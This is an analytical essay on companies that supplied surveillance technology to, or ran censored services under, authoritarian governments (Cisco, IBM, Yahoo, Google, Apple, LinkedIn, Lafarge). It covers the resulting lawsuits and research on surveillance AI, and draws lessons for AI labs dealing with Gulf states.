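Around 2000, China's security ministry set out to build the Golden Shield, a system to connect police databases and monitor internet use across the country. Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, won several contracts to design and build parts of it. In 2011 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China had banned in 1999, sued the company in California.

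The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had done much more than sell routers. They said its engineers had built a library of online behaviour patterns for recognising Falun Gong users, connected believers' profiles to a national network, trained security officers and regularly updated the system. They also alleged that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, had discussed the project's objectives with China's president, and that company brochures offered help with the *douzheng* (a Communist Party term for a campaign of persecution) of Falun Gong.

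All the victims in the suit said the police had identified them through the Golden Shield and then detained them. Most said officers had used information from the system while torturing them to make them renounce their beliefs. One man died of a beating in detention.

Cisco denies the allegations and says it sold standard products legally. If so, it was close to someone who sells a hammer to a stranger, but if its engineers designed tools to identify believers, it was closer to the consultants whom Lepora and Goodin count as joint wrongdoers.

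Some of the evidence supports the followers. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Cisco said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Other presentations called that material a "threat", according to *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026). But no court ever heard the case on its facts, so nobody has tested the most serious claims about custom design.

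### The Associated Press investigation

Cisco was one of many suppliers. Kang found that American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police and surveillance firms over 25 years, and had largely designed and built China's surveillance state.

In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a subsidiary of a state missile contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield. IBM also licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell i2, a program that finds connections between people in police data. IBM says it ended that relationship in 2014. Landasoft then built its own version, which one of its managers described in an email as "developed based on i2". It signed contracts with police in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority.

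The police used Landasoft's software in a system that combined records on much of the population and assigned people labels such as "went on pilgrimage". In one week of 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, was sent to a camp because the system had flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Because of a bug, the software also wrongly rated hundreds of people as high-risk, and Landasoft's engineers had to rush out a fix so that the authorities could release them.

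According to The Independent, the reporters worked from thousands of procurement records, leaked government blueprints and a large collection of Landasoft's emails, which they checked against phone numbers and public records. This is strong evidence that the companies made these sales. The companies mostly replied that they had obeyed the law. IBM called its old dealings "stale" and said any misuse today was outside its control.

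It is harder to know what China would have done without American suppliers. Valentin Weber, a researcher who studied the trade, told the AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero". By 2019 Chinese companies could replace many American products, partly because they had learned from them. American suppliers were therefore hard to replace when they signed the first contracts, but easy to replace two decades later.

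### Did the supplier want the abuse or only know about it?

Courts generally consider how much an accomplice's help contributed to the crime and the accomplice's state of mind. In the Cisco case, Judge Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, followed most international tribunals in requiring that the help have a substantial effect on the crime. In 2013 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had also required that the help be "specifically directed" at the crime, but it rejected that requirement a year later.

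Under the substantial-effect rule, a supplier can be liable even if its product has innocent uses. Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, gave satellite phones to rebels in Sierra Leone, and judges counted the phones as assistance because the rebels used them to coordinate operations in which they committed atrocities. Berzon also gave weight to the allegation that China could not have built the Golden Shield itself at the time. A case against a company might therefore be weaker if a rival was ready to supply the same thing, though the rule does not make that a complete defence.

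Judges disagree more about the supplier's state of mind.

| Test | What the supplier must have had in mind | Where it applies or has applied |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted to help the crime happen | Two American appeals courts; the treaty that created the International Criminal Court |
| Knowledge | It knew its help would assist the crime, or very probably would | Most tribunals since 1945; two other American appeals courts; France's highest criminal court |

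Two cases about the pesticide Zyklon B show how the knowledge test works. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted the owner and the deputy head of a company that had sold it to the SS, finding that they knew the SS was killing people with it. An American tribunal acquitted IG Farben executives of a similar charge because prosecutors had not proved that the executives knew about the killing.

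Few suppliers would be liable under the purpose test, even if they knew about the abuses, because a supplier usually wants to be paid and doesn't care what happens next. In 2009 an appeals court in New York dismissed a suit against Talisman, a Canadian oil company. The Sudanese government had used the company's airstrips to attack civilians, and the evidence suggested that Talisman knew about the attacks, but not that it wanted them. Under this test, Cisco would be liable only if the marketing about persecuting Falun Gong reflected a real aim, and Cisco could answer that its aim was to win a contract.

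Supporters of the purpose test worry that a looser rule would expose almost anyone who trades with a bad government to liability. Judge Robert Katzmann, who first proposed the test for these suits, argued in 2007 that purpose was the only standard every source of international law accepted. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2024), an order refusing to rehear the case, notes that Berzon relied heavily on Katzmann in deciding that accomplices can be liable at all. But she rejected his purpose requirement, arguing that its main source, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, was a political compromise that did not claim to restate existing law.

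The lab in the earlier example, whose monitoring reveals a list of bloggers to arrest, would probably pass the purpose test and fail the knowledge test if it kept serving the customer. Choosing not to monitor might not protect a lab, because judges can infer knowledge when abuses are widely reported, as those of the Gulf governments certainly are.

### How the American cases ended

Foreign victims brought most of these suits under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court left room for a narrow class of modern human rights claims.

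In 2002, South Africans sued dozens of companies over apartheid. Their government opposed the litigation until 2009, when it told the court that it no longer objected. That same year, a district judge allowed claims against IBM and several carmakers to go ahead. The remains of the bankrupt General Motors settled in 2012 for about $1.5 million, but the other companies kept fighting the claims. In 2015, the appeals court in New York dismissed the claims against IBM, ruling that the plaintiffs had to show purpose and that mere knowledge of how others might use its products was not enough. The judges did not find that the products had been harmless. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

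The Cisco suit got further. Earlier Supreme Court rulings had left little room for such suits, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* explains that they still allowed this one because Cisco was an American company and had allegedly designed the system in the United States. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit adopted the knowledge test and ruled that the allegations were enough for the case to continue.

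The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling on June 23, 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*. It held, six to three, that judges may not create any new kind of claim under the 1789 law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress can decide who may sue over foreign abuses, and that such suits interfere with foreign policy. The court also held that a separate law, which lets victims sue torturers, does not cover people who only helped them. Two of the three dissenting justices agreed with that part.

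Since no suit could go forward, the justices never had to choose between purpose and knowledge. They also did not clear Cisco of wrongdoing. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids aiding torture. She also doubted that a suit against an American company would damage relations with China when Congress and the State Department had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years.

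The ruling may also undo one of the few judgments that victims have won. In 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison, where the contractor CACI had supplied interrogators. CACI Premier Technology (2026) has since asked an appeals court to throw out the award because of the Cisco decision. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had filed a brief supporting the Falun Gong plaintiffs. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the decision prevents any effective examination of such claims under federal law.

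If an American lab's model helped a foreign government torture someone, that person would now have little chance of winning a suit against the lab in federal court. Congress could change this with a single statute. Victims can still try suing under state injury laws, though these are poorly suited to such cases.

### The French cases

French law lets victims join a criminal case as parties and ask an investigating judge to take it up, even if the prosecutor is reluctant. Two human rights groups did this against Amesys in October 2011. Paris prosecutors thought there weren't enough grounds to investigate, but a judge opened a case in 2012.

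The investigation has moved slowly. According to TRIAL International, in 2021, fourteen years after the contract, judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. An appeals court confirmed the charges against the company and the executives in 2022 and dropped those against the employees. FIDH, one of the two groups behind the complaint, reported the other as saying that the decision opened the way to the first French trial of a company for complicity in torture. The investigation was still going on in April 2025.

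Lafarge, a French building-materials company, kept a cement factory running in Syria during the civil war by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. In 2021, France's highest criminal court ruled in the Lafarge case that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knows that others are committing them or will commit them, and its help makes those crimes easier to commit. The company does not have to share the perpetrators' aims, and a purely commercial motive is no excuse. Lafarge and several former managers also went on trial in Paris on a separate charge of financing terrorism. ECCHR's *Weekly report 04.11 05.11 Lafarge trial* describes defence lawyers spending the opening days on constitutional and procedural objections.

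Lafarge paid its heaviest penalty in the United States, where it pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million. Its Syrian business had taken in about $70 million in sales under the arrangement. American law severely punishes support for a listed terrorist group, but it has no equivalent for companies that sell to a government that tortures people, least of all a US ally.

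### The UN Guiding Principles

A company can obey the law and still fall short of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, though many companies have promised to follow them.

Under the principles, a company should investigate how its business might harm people, act on what it finds, check whether its action worked and report publicly. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help repair the damage. If a customer uses its product to do harm and the company did not contribute, the company should still use whatever leverage it has to stop the abuse. If it doesn't have enough leverage, it should look for more, and should consider ending the relationship if it can't find any.

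By this standard, Polaroid should have checked that its distributor was obeying the ban, and Nokia Siemens should have studied Iran's security services before delivering the monitoring centre. IBM's reply that misuse of its old systems is outside its control would not be enough, because a company can help repair past harm even after losing control of a product.

According to Ruggie's commentary, a company's support for human rights in other ways also does not offset a failure to respect them in its own operations. A lab could not excuse its part in a dissident's arrest by pointing to its safety research. A defender of the lesser-evil argument would reject such a strict rule when the stakes are high enough, but a lab that publicly endorses the principles has accepted it.

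The principles fit companies that sell to a repressive government better than companies that take its investment. They cover harm connected to a company's operations, products or services, and a government that jails its critics doesn't usually need the products of every company it owns shares in to do so.

### Early warnings, middlemen and small penalties

The suppliers usually had a warning, or could easily have found one, well before the worst publicity. Polaroid's employees spoke up seven years before the company left South Africa. Kang reports that researchers said surveillance technology could be used for repression while American companies were still competing for the first Golden Shield contracts. Congress later questioned several of those companies. Even so, Dell and its former subsidiary VMware were selling software and storage to police and police data suppliers in Tibet and Xinjiang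 as late as 2022. These companies had the information but lacked anyone with the authority to cancel a sale because of it.

Middlemen made the warnings easier to ignore. Polaroid's film reached the government through Frank & Hirsch, and IBM's i2 reached Chinese police through Landasoft. OpenAI's agreement with Inception42 to promote OpenAI models across the Emirates creates a similar risk if only the partner knows who the final users are.

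When a company left, its product usually stayed in use. IBM's computers remained in South Africa, Landasoft copied i2, and the interception businesses of Nokia Siemens and Amesys found new owners and customers. A lab can prevent this with models on its own servers, but not with chips in a customer's data centre.

The companies that sold technology paid very little as a result. No court has ordered Polaroid, IBM, Nokia Siemens, Amesys or Cisco to pay damages over these sales. Their costs came mostly from legal fees, boycotts and bad publicity. Most contract values are not public, so nobody can say for certain that these costs were smaller than the revenue, though they very likely were for Polaroid and Cisco.

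Lafarge's American penalty might be large enough to deter other companies. It was about eleven times Lafarge's Syrian sales, so a company comparing the two figures would refuse a similar deal if it thought the chance of punishment was above 9 percent. If the penalty had only equalled the sales, the deal would have looked worthwhile unless punishment was certain. For technology sales to recognised governments, both the penalty and the chance of punishment have been close to zero.

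### Famous cases are not a random sample

These cases became famous because something went badly wrong and evidence of it reached the public, so they can't show how often a sale to a repressive government leads to abuse. Suppose companies made a thousand such sales and twenty became scandals. The rate of abuse would be 2 percent if the other 980 did no harm, but 50 percent if another 480 led to abuses that nobody discovered.

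The bias can make these sales look either more or less harmful than they were. Journalists ignore the many phone networks where police use interception equipment only to catch criminals. But they learned about Amesys largely because Gaddafi fell and his security services left their files behind, whereas comparable files in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would still be under guard. A fairer sample would start from a complete list of sales, such as a government's export licences, and follow each one whether or not anyone had complained.

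The cases also all concern products that could identify, track or listen to people. They are a good guide to what can happen when a lab sells to a security service, but not to student subscriptions or food-import permits, and still less to selling shares. Fiat, the Italian carmaker, is a closer precedent for selling shares. In 1976 it sold about a tenth of its shares to a Libyan state bank for roughly $400 million and gave the bank seats on its board. The investment became an embarrassment as relations between Gaddafi and Washington worsened and the Pentagon grew wary of doing business with Fiat. In 1986 the Libyans sold their stake for about $3 billion. The clearest harm was that Gaddafi's government had become much richer, as Abu Dhabi has through MGX's stake in Anthropic.

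## What came of running consumer services under authoritarian rules?

Cisco's customers in China included the security ministry, but Yahoo, Google, Apple and LinkedIn went there to serve consumers. In return for permission to operate, they agreed to censor what people could see, answer police requests for data, or both. A lab that sells chatbot subscriptions in an authoritarian state would be in a similar position.

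### Yahoo and the journalist Shi Tao

Yahoo opened its Chinese business in 1999. Its co-founder Jerry Yang later said that the US government was encouraging trade with China, and that Yahoo believed access to information would transform people's lives. In 2002 the company signed a Chinese industry pledge to keep its services free of information that might endanger state security or social stability.

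In April 2004 Shi Tao, a business reporter, used his Yahoo account to send a pro-democracy website abroad a government directive telling journalists not to cover the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. State security officers asked Yahoo's Beijing office who owned the account, and Yahoo told them. A court convicted Shi a year later and sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! exec apologizes for giving Congress false information on China data handover* (2007). MIT Technology Review's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Attacks Yahoo* (2007) reports that information from Yahoo also helped to jail Wang Xiaoning, a democracy activist, for ten years, and that there were credible reports of torture in both cases.

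Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress in February 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation into Shi. *Yahoo! Inc.’s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript of a second hearing in November 2007, shows that this was false. The police order had mentioned "state secrets", and Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing had a copy. Callahan learned this in October 2006 but did not tell the committee. He apologised at the second hearing but maintained that the phrase had not revealed that the case was political. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, thought that anyone working in China would have recognised it as a standard charge against dissidents. Lepora and Goodin's test covers what a contributor should have known, so by that test there were grounds for considering Yahoo complicit.

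Callahan's better defence was that he could not ask local employees to resist the police and "put their own freedom at risk". This excuses the employees, who were in much the same position as the bank teller at gunpoint. It is a weaker excuse for Yahoo, because the company had chosen to run an email service from Beijing and, according to Lantos, had no procedure for its American headquarters to review police requests.

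Yang apologised to Shi's mother and Wang's wife, who were sitting behind him, and Yahoo settled the families' lawsuit a week later. It also put about $17 million into a fund to help jailed dissidents. Shi left prison in 2013. In 2017, former prisoners sued, alleging that only about 4 percent of the fund's money had gone to jailed dissidents.

By the time of the second hearing, Yahoo had given its Chinese business to Alibaba, a Chinese company, in return for about 40 percent of Alibaba. Yang sat on Alibaba's board but did not control it. Lantos pointed out that Yahoo China would still give a dissident's emails to the police if the police asked for them. Yahoo would profit from that business but could not stop it from handing over the emails.

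### Google's censored search engine

Google first served Chinese users from abroad, without censoring anything. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006) explained to Congress why the company changed its approach. China's filters made Google unreachable about 10 percent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of its Chinese rival Baidu. Between 2003 and 2005, Baidu's share of the search market rose from 2.5 to 46 percent, while Google's fell below 30 percent. Google could fix the delays only by putting servers in China, and the licence to do so required censorship.

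In January 2006 Google launched a censored site, Google.cn. It promised to tell users when it had removed results, keep Gmail and other services with personal data out of China, and leave its uncensored Chinese-language site open. It estimated that the filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of searches and said it would reconsider if the plan failed. A year later its co-founder Sergey Brin conceded that the decision had been bad for the business because it damaged the company's reputation.

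Chinese police had obtained emails from Yahoo's Beijing office, but they could not do the same with Gmail because it had no servers in China. In January 2010, however, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it and more than twenty other American companies, and that outsiders were routinely getting into the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. Google (2010) gave these attacks and tighter limits on free speech as its reasons for ending its censorship. Chinese officials insisted that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement", so on March 22 Google began sending users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. It kept its research and sales staff in mainland China.

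Google's market share in China makes it less likely that the company was presenting a commercial failure as a matter of principle, as some people suspected. CIO's *Google search share falls again in China* (2010) puts its share at 35.6 percent at the end of 2009. That was well behind Baidu but higher than in 2005, although the 2005 and 2009 figures come from different research organisations. By the end of 2010, Google's share had fallen to 19.6 percent. Four years later, China was blocking nearly all of its services.

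### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building another censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), managers had told the team in July to have it ready to launch, and many employees first learned of it from the news. A prototype reportedly linked searches to users' phone numbers. In 2006 Google had refused to keep that kind of personal information in China.

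About 1,400 employees signed a letter protesting that Google had made the decision in secret "even with the AI Principles in place", as Fortune (2018) reports. Google had published those principles two months earlier, after a staff revolt over its work on military drones.

A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* (2019) gives much of the credit to hundreds of Google employees and more than 70 human rights groups. Political pressure probably helped too, since Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called on Google to stop. BuzzFeed News reported that the executive did not rule out other projects for China.

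### Apple's apps and customer data

Apple has stayed in China, where it has customers and factories. Its longtime chief executive, Tim Cook, often called privacy a fundamental human right. But after a Chinese cybersecurity law took effect in 2017, Apple agreed to move Chinese customers' iCloud data, including their emails, photos and contacts, to servers run by a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple promised to keep control of the encryption keys and to allow no back doors.

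In May 2021 a New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Bangkok Post, found that Chinese state employees managed the computers and that the keys were in the same data centres as the data. The Guizhou company also legally owned the data. American law had long barred Apple from giving such data to Chinese police, who could now ask the Guizhou company instead. Apple replied that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security.

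According to AppleInsider's *Report details security compromises Apple has made to placate China*, Apple said it had given the Chinese authorities no iCloud contents before the change and had provided them in nine cases since. Nine cases are far from mass surveillance, but security experts told the Times that Apple could do almost nothing to stop the government from taking more.

The Times also found that tens of thousands of apps had disappeared from Apple's Chinese store. Most were games, which need a licence in China, but others were foreign news apps, gay dating services and encrypted messengers. Apple's staff and software screened apps for forbidden topics in advance, so the government did not have to order each removal. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, admitted that his team rationalised removals by saying they were only enforcing a country's laws.

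### LinkedIn's slow exit

LinkedIn opened a Chinese version in February 2014. Its chief executive, Jeff Weiner, said the company opposed censorship but that staying away would deny Chinese professionals a way to connect with the rest of the world. He promised to restrict content "only when and to the extent required", according to the Associated Press's *LinkedIn to launch site in Chinese* (2014).

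LinkedIn broke that promise within four months. Around the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, it told the journalist Rob Schmitz that it would block posts made in China from being seen anywhere in the world, to protect its members in China. The Macau Daily Times reported that LinkedIn then reviewed the policy.

By 2021 LinkedIn had 54 million Chinese users, according to McGregor (2021). Officials had been pressing it since March to police its content more strictly, and it had blocked several American journalists' profiles in China. In October it announced that it would close its Chinese site, citing "greater compliance requirements", and replace it with a jobs app without a news feed. The company conceded that it had done better at helping people find jobs than at helping them share information.

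Fortune (2023) reports that even the jobs app worried regulators, because foreigners could still write directly to Chinese employees. The app also had only 959,600 monthly users in March 2023, compared with 18.5 million for its local competitor 51job, according to TechHQ's *The end of LinkedIn in China*. LinkedIn shut the app down that August.

### Do demands grow once a company depends on the market?

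Apple and LinkedIn both faced growing demands in China. Apple resisted an order to remove the New York Times app in 2012 but complied in 2017, and the following year it moved its customers' data. LinkedIn first blocked some posts and later ran a site where nobody could post. In 2014, a commentator quoted by the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *LinkedIn Allows Censorship in Mainland China* warned that the steps needed to satisfy Beijing "can increase over time".

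Dependence does not explain the growth in demands very well. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, earned very little of its revenue in China, yet the demands on LinkedIn also grew. Xi Jinping's government was tightening control over the whole internet in those years, including over Chinese companies. Yahoo revealed Shi's identity when its Chinese business was only about five years old. It seems more likely that the government asks every company for more when it wants more control, and that dependence affects which companies can refuse.

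A company can also gradually censor more without any new government demand. Once Apple had staff and software for finding forbidden apps, it could remove another one without anyone having to make a difficult decision.

### Is leaving ruinous?

| Company | Period | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2010 | $250–600 million | 0.9–2.1% | Closed its search engine |
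| Microsoft, owner of LinkedIn | 2024 | Not stated | About 1.5% | Had closed LinkedIn's Chinese services |
| Apple | Fiscal 2025 | $64.4 billion | 15.5% | Stayed |

The Google estimate comes from *Google defends shrinking China market share* (McDonald, 2010), and Microsoft's president gave Congress the figure for his company. Apple's sales come from OpenCapital's *China — Net Sales*, which covers Greater China, including Hong Kong and Taiwan.

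Google continued to prosper after it closed its Chinese site. Its shares fell by less than half a percent that day, and its annual revenue grew from about $29 billion in 2010 to $137 billion in 2018. But it lost a growing market. Baidu's core business, mostly search advertising, took in about $11 billion in 2018. If Google had stayed and earned half as much, its revenue would have been about 4 percent higher. Google could easily do without that money, though the amount was large enough to help explain Dragonfly.

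Apple has much more to lose. Greater China supplied 15.3 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), and 17.8 percent in the quarter before Christmas 2025. If Apple had lost a sixth of its sales in fiscal 2026 and its profit had fallen in proportion, it would still have made about $110 billion instead of $132 billion.

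So Apple could survive without its Chinese customers, but losing its Chinese factories would be much worse. In 2021 Apple assembled nearly all of its products in China, and although it has since moved some iPhone production to India, it could not quickly replace the rest. China would also suffer, because those factories employ a great many people, so Apple has some leverage. The Times reports that Cook resisted the government several times.

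A company that earns only a small share of its revenue in an authoritarian country can afford to leave, but it may still choose to stay. Microsoft closed LinkedIn's Chinese services but kept its censored search engine, Bing, running in China.

### The case for staying

Google's original argument was good. If fewer than 2 percent of searches were affected, people looking for a doctor, a train or a physics paper got a faster service and lost almost nothing. Google also told users when it had removed something, which Schrage said no other company had done before. Yang similarly argued in 2007 that, despite censorship, Chinese people knew more than ever about public health, corruption and the environment.

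The percentage can mislead, though, because a filter that affects one search in fifty can still hide every honest account of the Tiananmen massacre. It also leaves out the harm to people like Shi. Millions of people found Yahoo's email useful, but that didn't compensate him for his years in prison. Google's decision to offer search without Gmail was a sensible response to this problem, because users still got most of the benefit and there were no mailboxes for the police to demand.

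Nearly all the business that Google lost in the months after it left China went to Baidu, which also censored its results. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died of cancer after paying for an ineffective treatment at a hospital he had found through Baidu's paid search results. Regulators then ordered Baidu to change how it displayed paid results. Competition from Google might have forced Baidu to improve sooner, though Google itself forfeited $500 million in 2011 to settle a US investigation into illegal pharmacy advertisements.

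People who used LinkedIn to look for work in China could easily switch to 51job, but LinkedIn's connection to professionals abroad was harder to replace.

Apple's phones can also help people whom the government wants to silence. In 2022 some Chinese protesters used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones, to spread messages against Xi. That November Apple changed phones in China so that they could accept files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time. It later made the same change worldwide and did not say whether Beijing had asked for the restriction. Apple's presence in China helped the protesters, but Apple then made AirDrop less useful to them, so the case for staying in such a country depends on what a company will refuse to do there.

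### The Global Network Initiative

At the 2007 hearing, Yang told Congress that internet companies were negotiating a code of conduct with human rights groups, academics and investors, and promised it would have "real teeth". Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the resulting Global Network Initiative (GNI) with these groups in October 2008. Members agree to interpret government demands narrowly, to ask for them in writing, to study the risks to human rights before entering a market and to let outsiders assess their conduct. They may still obey local laws that require censorship.

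Representative Chris Smith thought Yahoo's behaviour showed that nobody should trust such a code to protect vulnerable people. He wanted a law to stop American companies from giving repressive governments information that identified their users, unless the Justice Department found a legitimate reason. Congress never passed it. Amnesty International helped negotiate the code but declined to join because it found the final version too weak.

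The GNI's approach has sometimes worked. Before Yahoo expanded in Vietnam, it studied the risks to users and decided to put its servers in Singapore, where Vietnamese police could not simply demand the data. If Yahoo had taken the same precaution for its Chinese users, it might have saved Shi.

But Google belonged to the GNI while it was secretly building Dragonfly. In 2016 the GNI's board found that LinkedIn and four other members were making good-faith efforts to follow the principles, although LinkedIn was censoring its Chinese site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had left in 2013 because secret US surveillance orders prevented the companies from telling other members what they were doing.

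The GNI did not solve the problem of rivals ready to step in. In the earlier game, a fine kept both labs from selling, but the GNI can't fine anyone, and its harshest penalty is expulsion. Baidu had no reason to join, and Apple was not a member when it moved its customers' data to Guizhou. A code for frontier AI labs could cover more of its market because few companies build frontier models, but it would need a real penalty and could not cover models that anyone can download.

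### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

An AI lab could easily repeat Yahoo's mistake. People tell chatbots about their health, beliefs and plans, so a chat history can be far more revealing than the email that sent Shi to prison. If OpenAI stores Emirati users' conversations in the UAE, or has employees there who can retrieve them, the police can demand that it hand them over, as Chinese authorities did with Yahoo. Keeping the data and those employees outside the country would put OpenAI closer to Google's position in 2006.

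Censorship by a chatbot may be harder to notice than a missing search result. OpenAI has promised, much as Google did, to tell users when local law makes ChatGPT omit something. But a search engine links to other writers' pages, while a chatbot writes a complete answer, and readers may not suspect that it leaves out the main point.

The four companies' experience is less useful for judging investment, because none of them got into trouble over a Chinese state fund owning its shares. By the earlier rough estimate, Gulf funds supplied perhaps 14 percent of the money Anthropic had raised before it went public, close to China's share of Apple's revenue. But Apple has to earn its Chinese revenue again every year, while Anthropic keeps the money even if MGX never invests again. Anthropic therefore risks less by offending its Gulf investors than Apple does by offending Beijing.

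OpenAI could end up in a position more like Apple's. If it comes to rely on the Abu Dhabi data centres to serve its customers, it will depend on buildings it cannot move out of the government's reach. It would then find it hard to leave even if it earned very little from Emirati customers.

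## Does selling or refusing change how a government behaves?

A lab may sell to an authoritarian government in the hope that foreign companies will gradually make the country freer, or refuse in the hope of leaving the police less able to repress people. One company's history can't confirm either hope, because nobody knows how China would have treated dissidents if Cisco or Google had acted differently. Researchers get closer to an answer by comparing many places that acquired a technology at different times or in different amounts.

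### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with makers of facial-recognition software.

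Unrest led the police to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

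It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures where the weather favoured protest equally but the police owned different amounts of AI. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affected whether people elsewhere joined in.

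Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protesting raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Cameras alone did not change the effect of the weather, but cameras and AI together cut it by at least half. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies bought had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the police AI result merely reflects competent or technology-minded local governments.

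Although the weather was random, prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for several of these, including police hiring, and the result held. The statistical evidence is not overwhelming, since in two of the four versions of the analysis, chance alone would produce an effect this strong between 5 and 10 percent of the time. They also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

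The sellers benefited too. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, perhaps because police video had helped them train their software.

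If a foreign lab refuses a police contract, a rival may get the money and data instead, making it better able to replace the lab next time. A lab that accepts gets the money and data itself, which gives it a reason to want the next police contract.

### Surveillance and arrests

*AI-tocracy* counts protests but doesn't track what happened to the protesters. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines arrests and public spending under the Golden Shield, the police network that Cisco helped build. China completed the network in some places before others, so Xu could compare how those places changed.

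The first phase linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and about 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures had finished it by 2005. Xu estimated from the budgets of about 2,860 counties that the completed system raised local security spending by 3.6 to 11.6 percent, depending on the statistical method.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. The authorities there arrested roughly 0.1 more political activists per county each year than elsewhere. The average was only 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. Across the pilot counties, that comes to about 66 extra arrests a year. This is few for a country of China's size, though jailing one organiser can frighten many other people.

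Xu argues that surveillance leads to arrests because it shows rulers who their opponents are. Without it, a ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to keep nearly everyone content, for example with clinics and support for farmers. Once the police can identify the organisers, arresting them is cheaper. Consistent with this, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with completed systems. If Xu is right, surveillance can leave people worse off even if they never protest.

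Officials chose the pilot counties, so those counties may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture. But arrests had followed almost the same trend in both groups before the pilot, and past arrests did not predict which counties officials chose. By 2017 the gap between the groups had closed, perhaps because the police had already jailed most activists or because the remaining activists had learned to hide.

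Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on income from natural resources. Gulf monarchies with oil and gas can afford both surveillance and generous public services, so the finding about arrests is a better guide to what might happen there than the finding about welfare.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same economists, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, and the United States came second with 215.

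China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy, compared with its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, but not in the two years before, which suggests they were responding to protests.

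Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, beginning in 2018. These limits don't explain why autocracies favour Chinese suppliers, because the pattern was similar before 2018. The data also don't show that the limits reduced any government's surveillance.

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more. Beraja and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler who is tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections for the same reason. The estimated decline was about as large for purchases from the United States, though less certain. These estimates provide no evidence that buying American surveillance technology is associated with better political outcomes, although OpenAI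 presents its Gulf deals as an alternative to Chinese AI.

The study's most striking comparison is also its weakest, because the difference could be due to chance. Of the 21 countries that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the six new democracies had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, there would be about an 11 percent chance that one or none of them would be heavy buyers.

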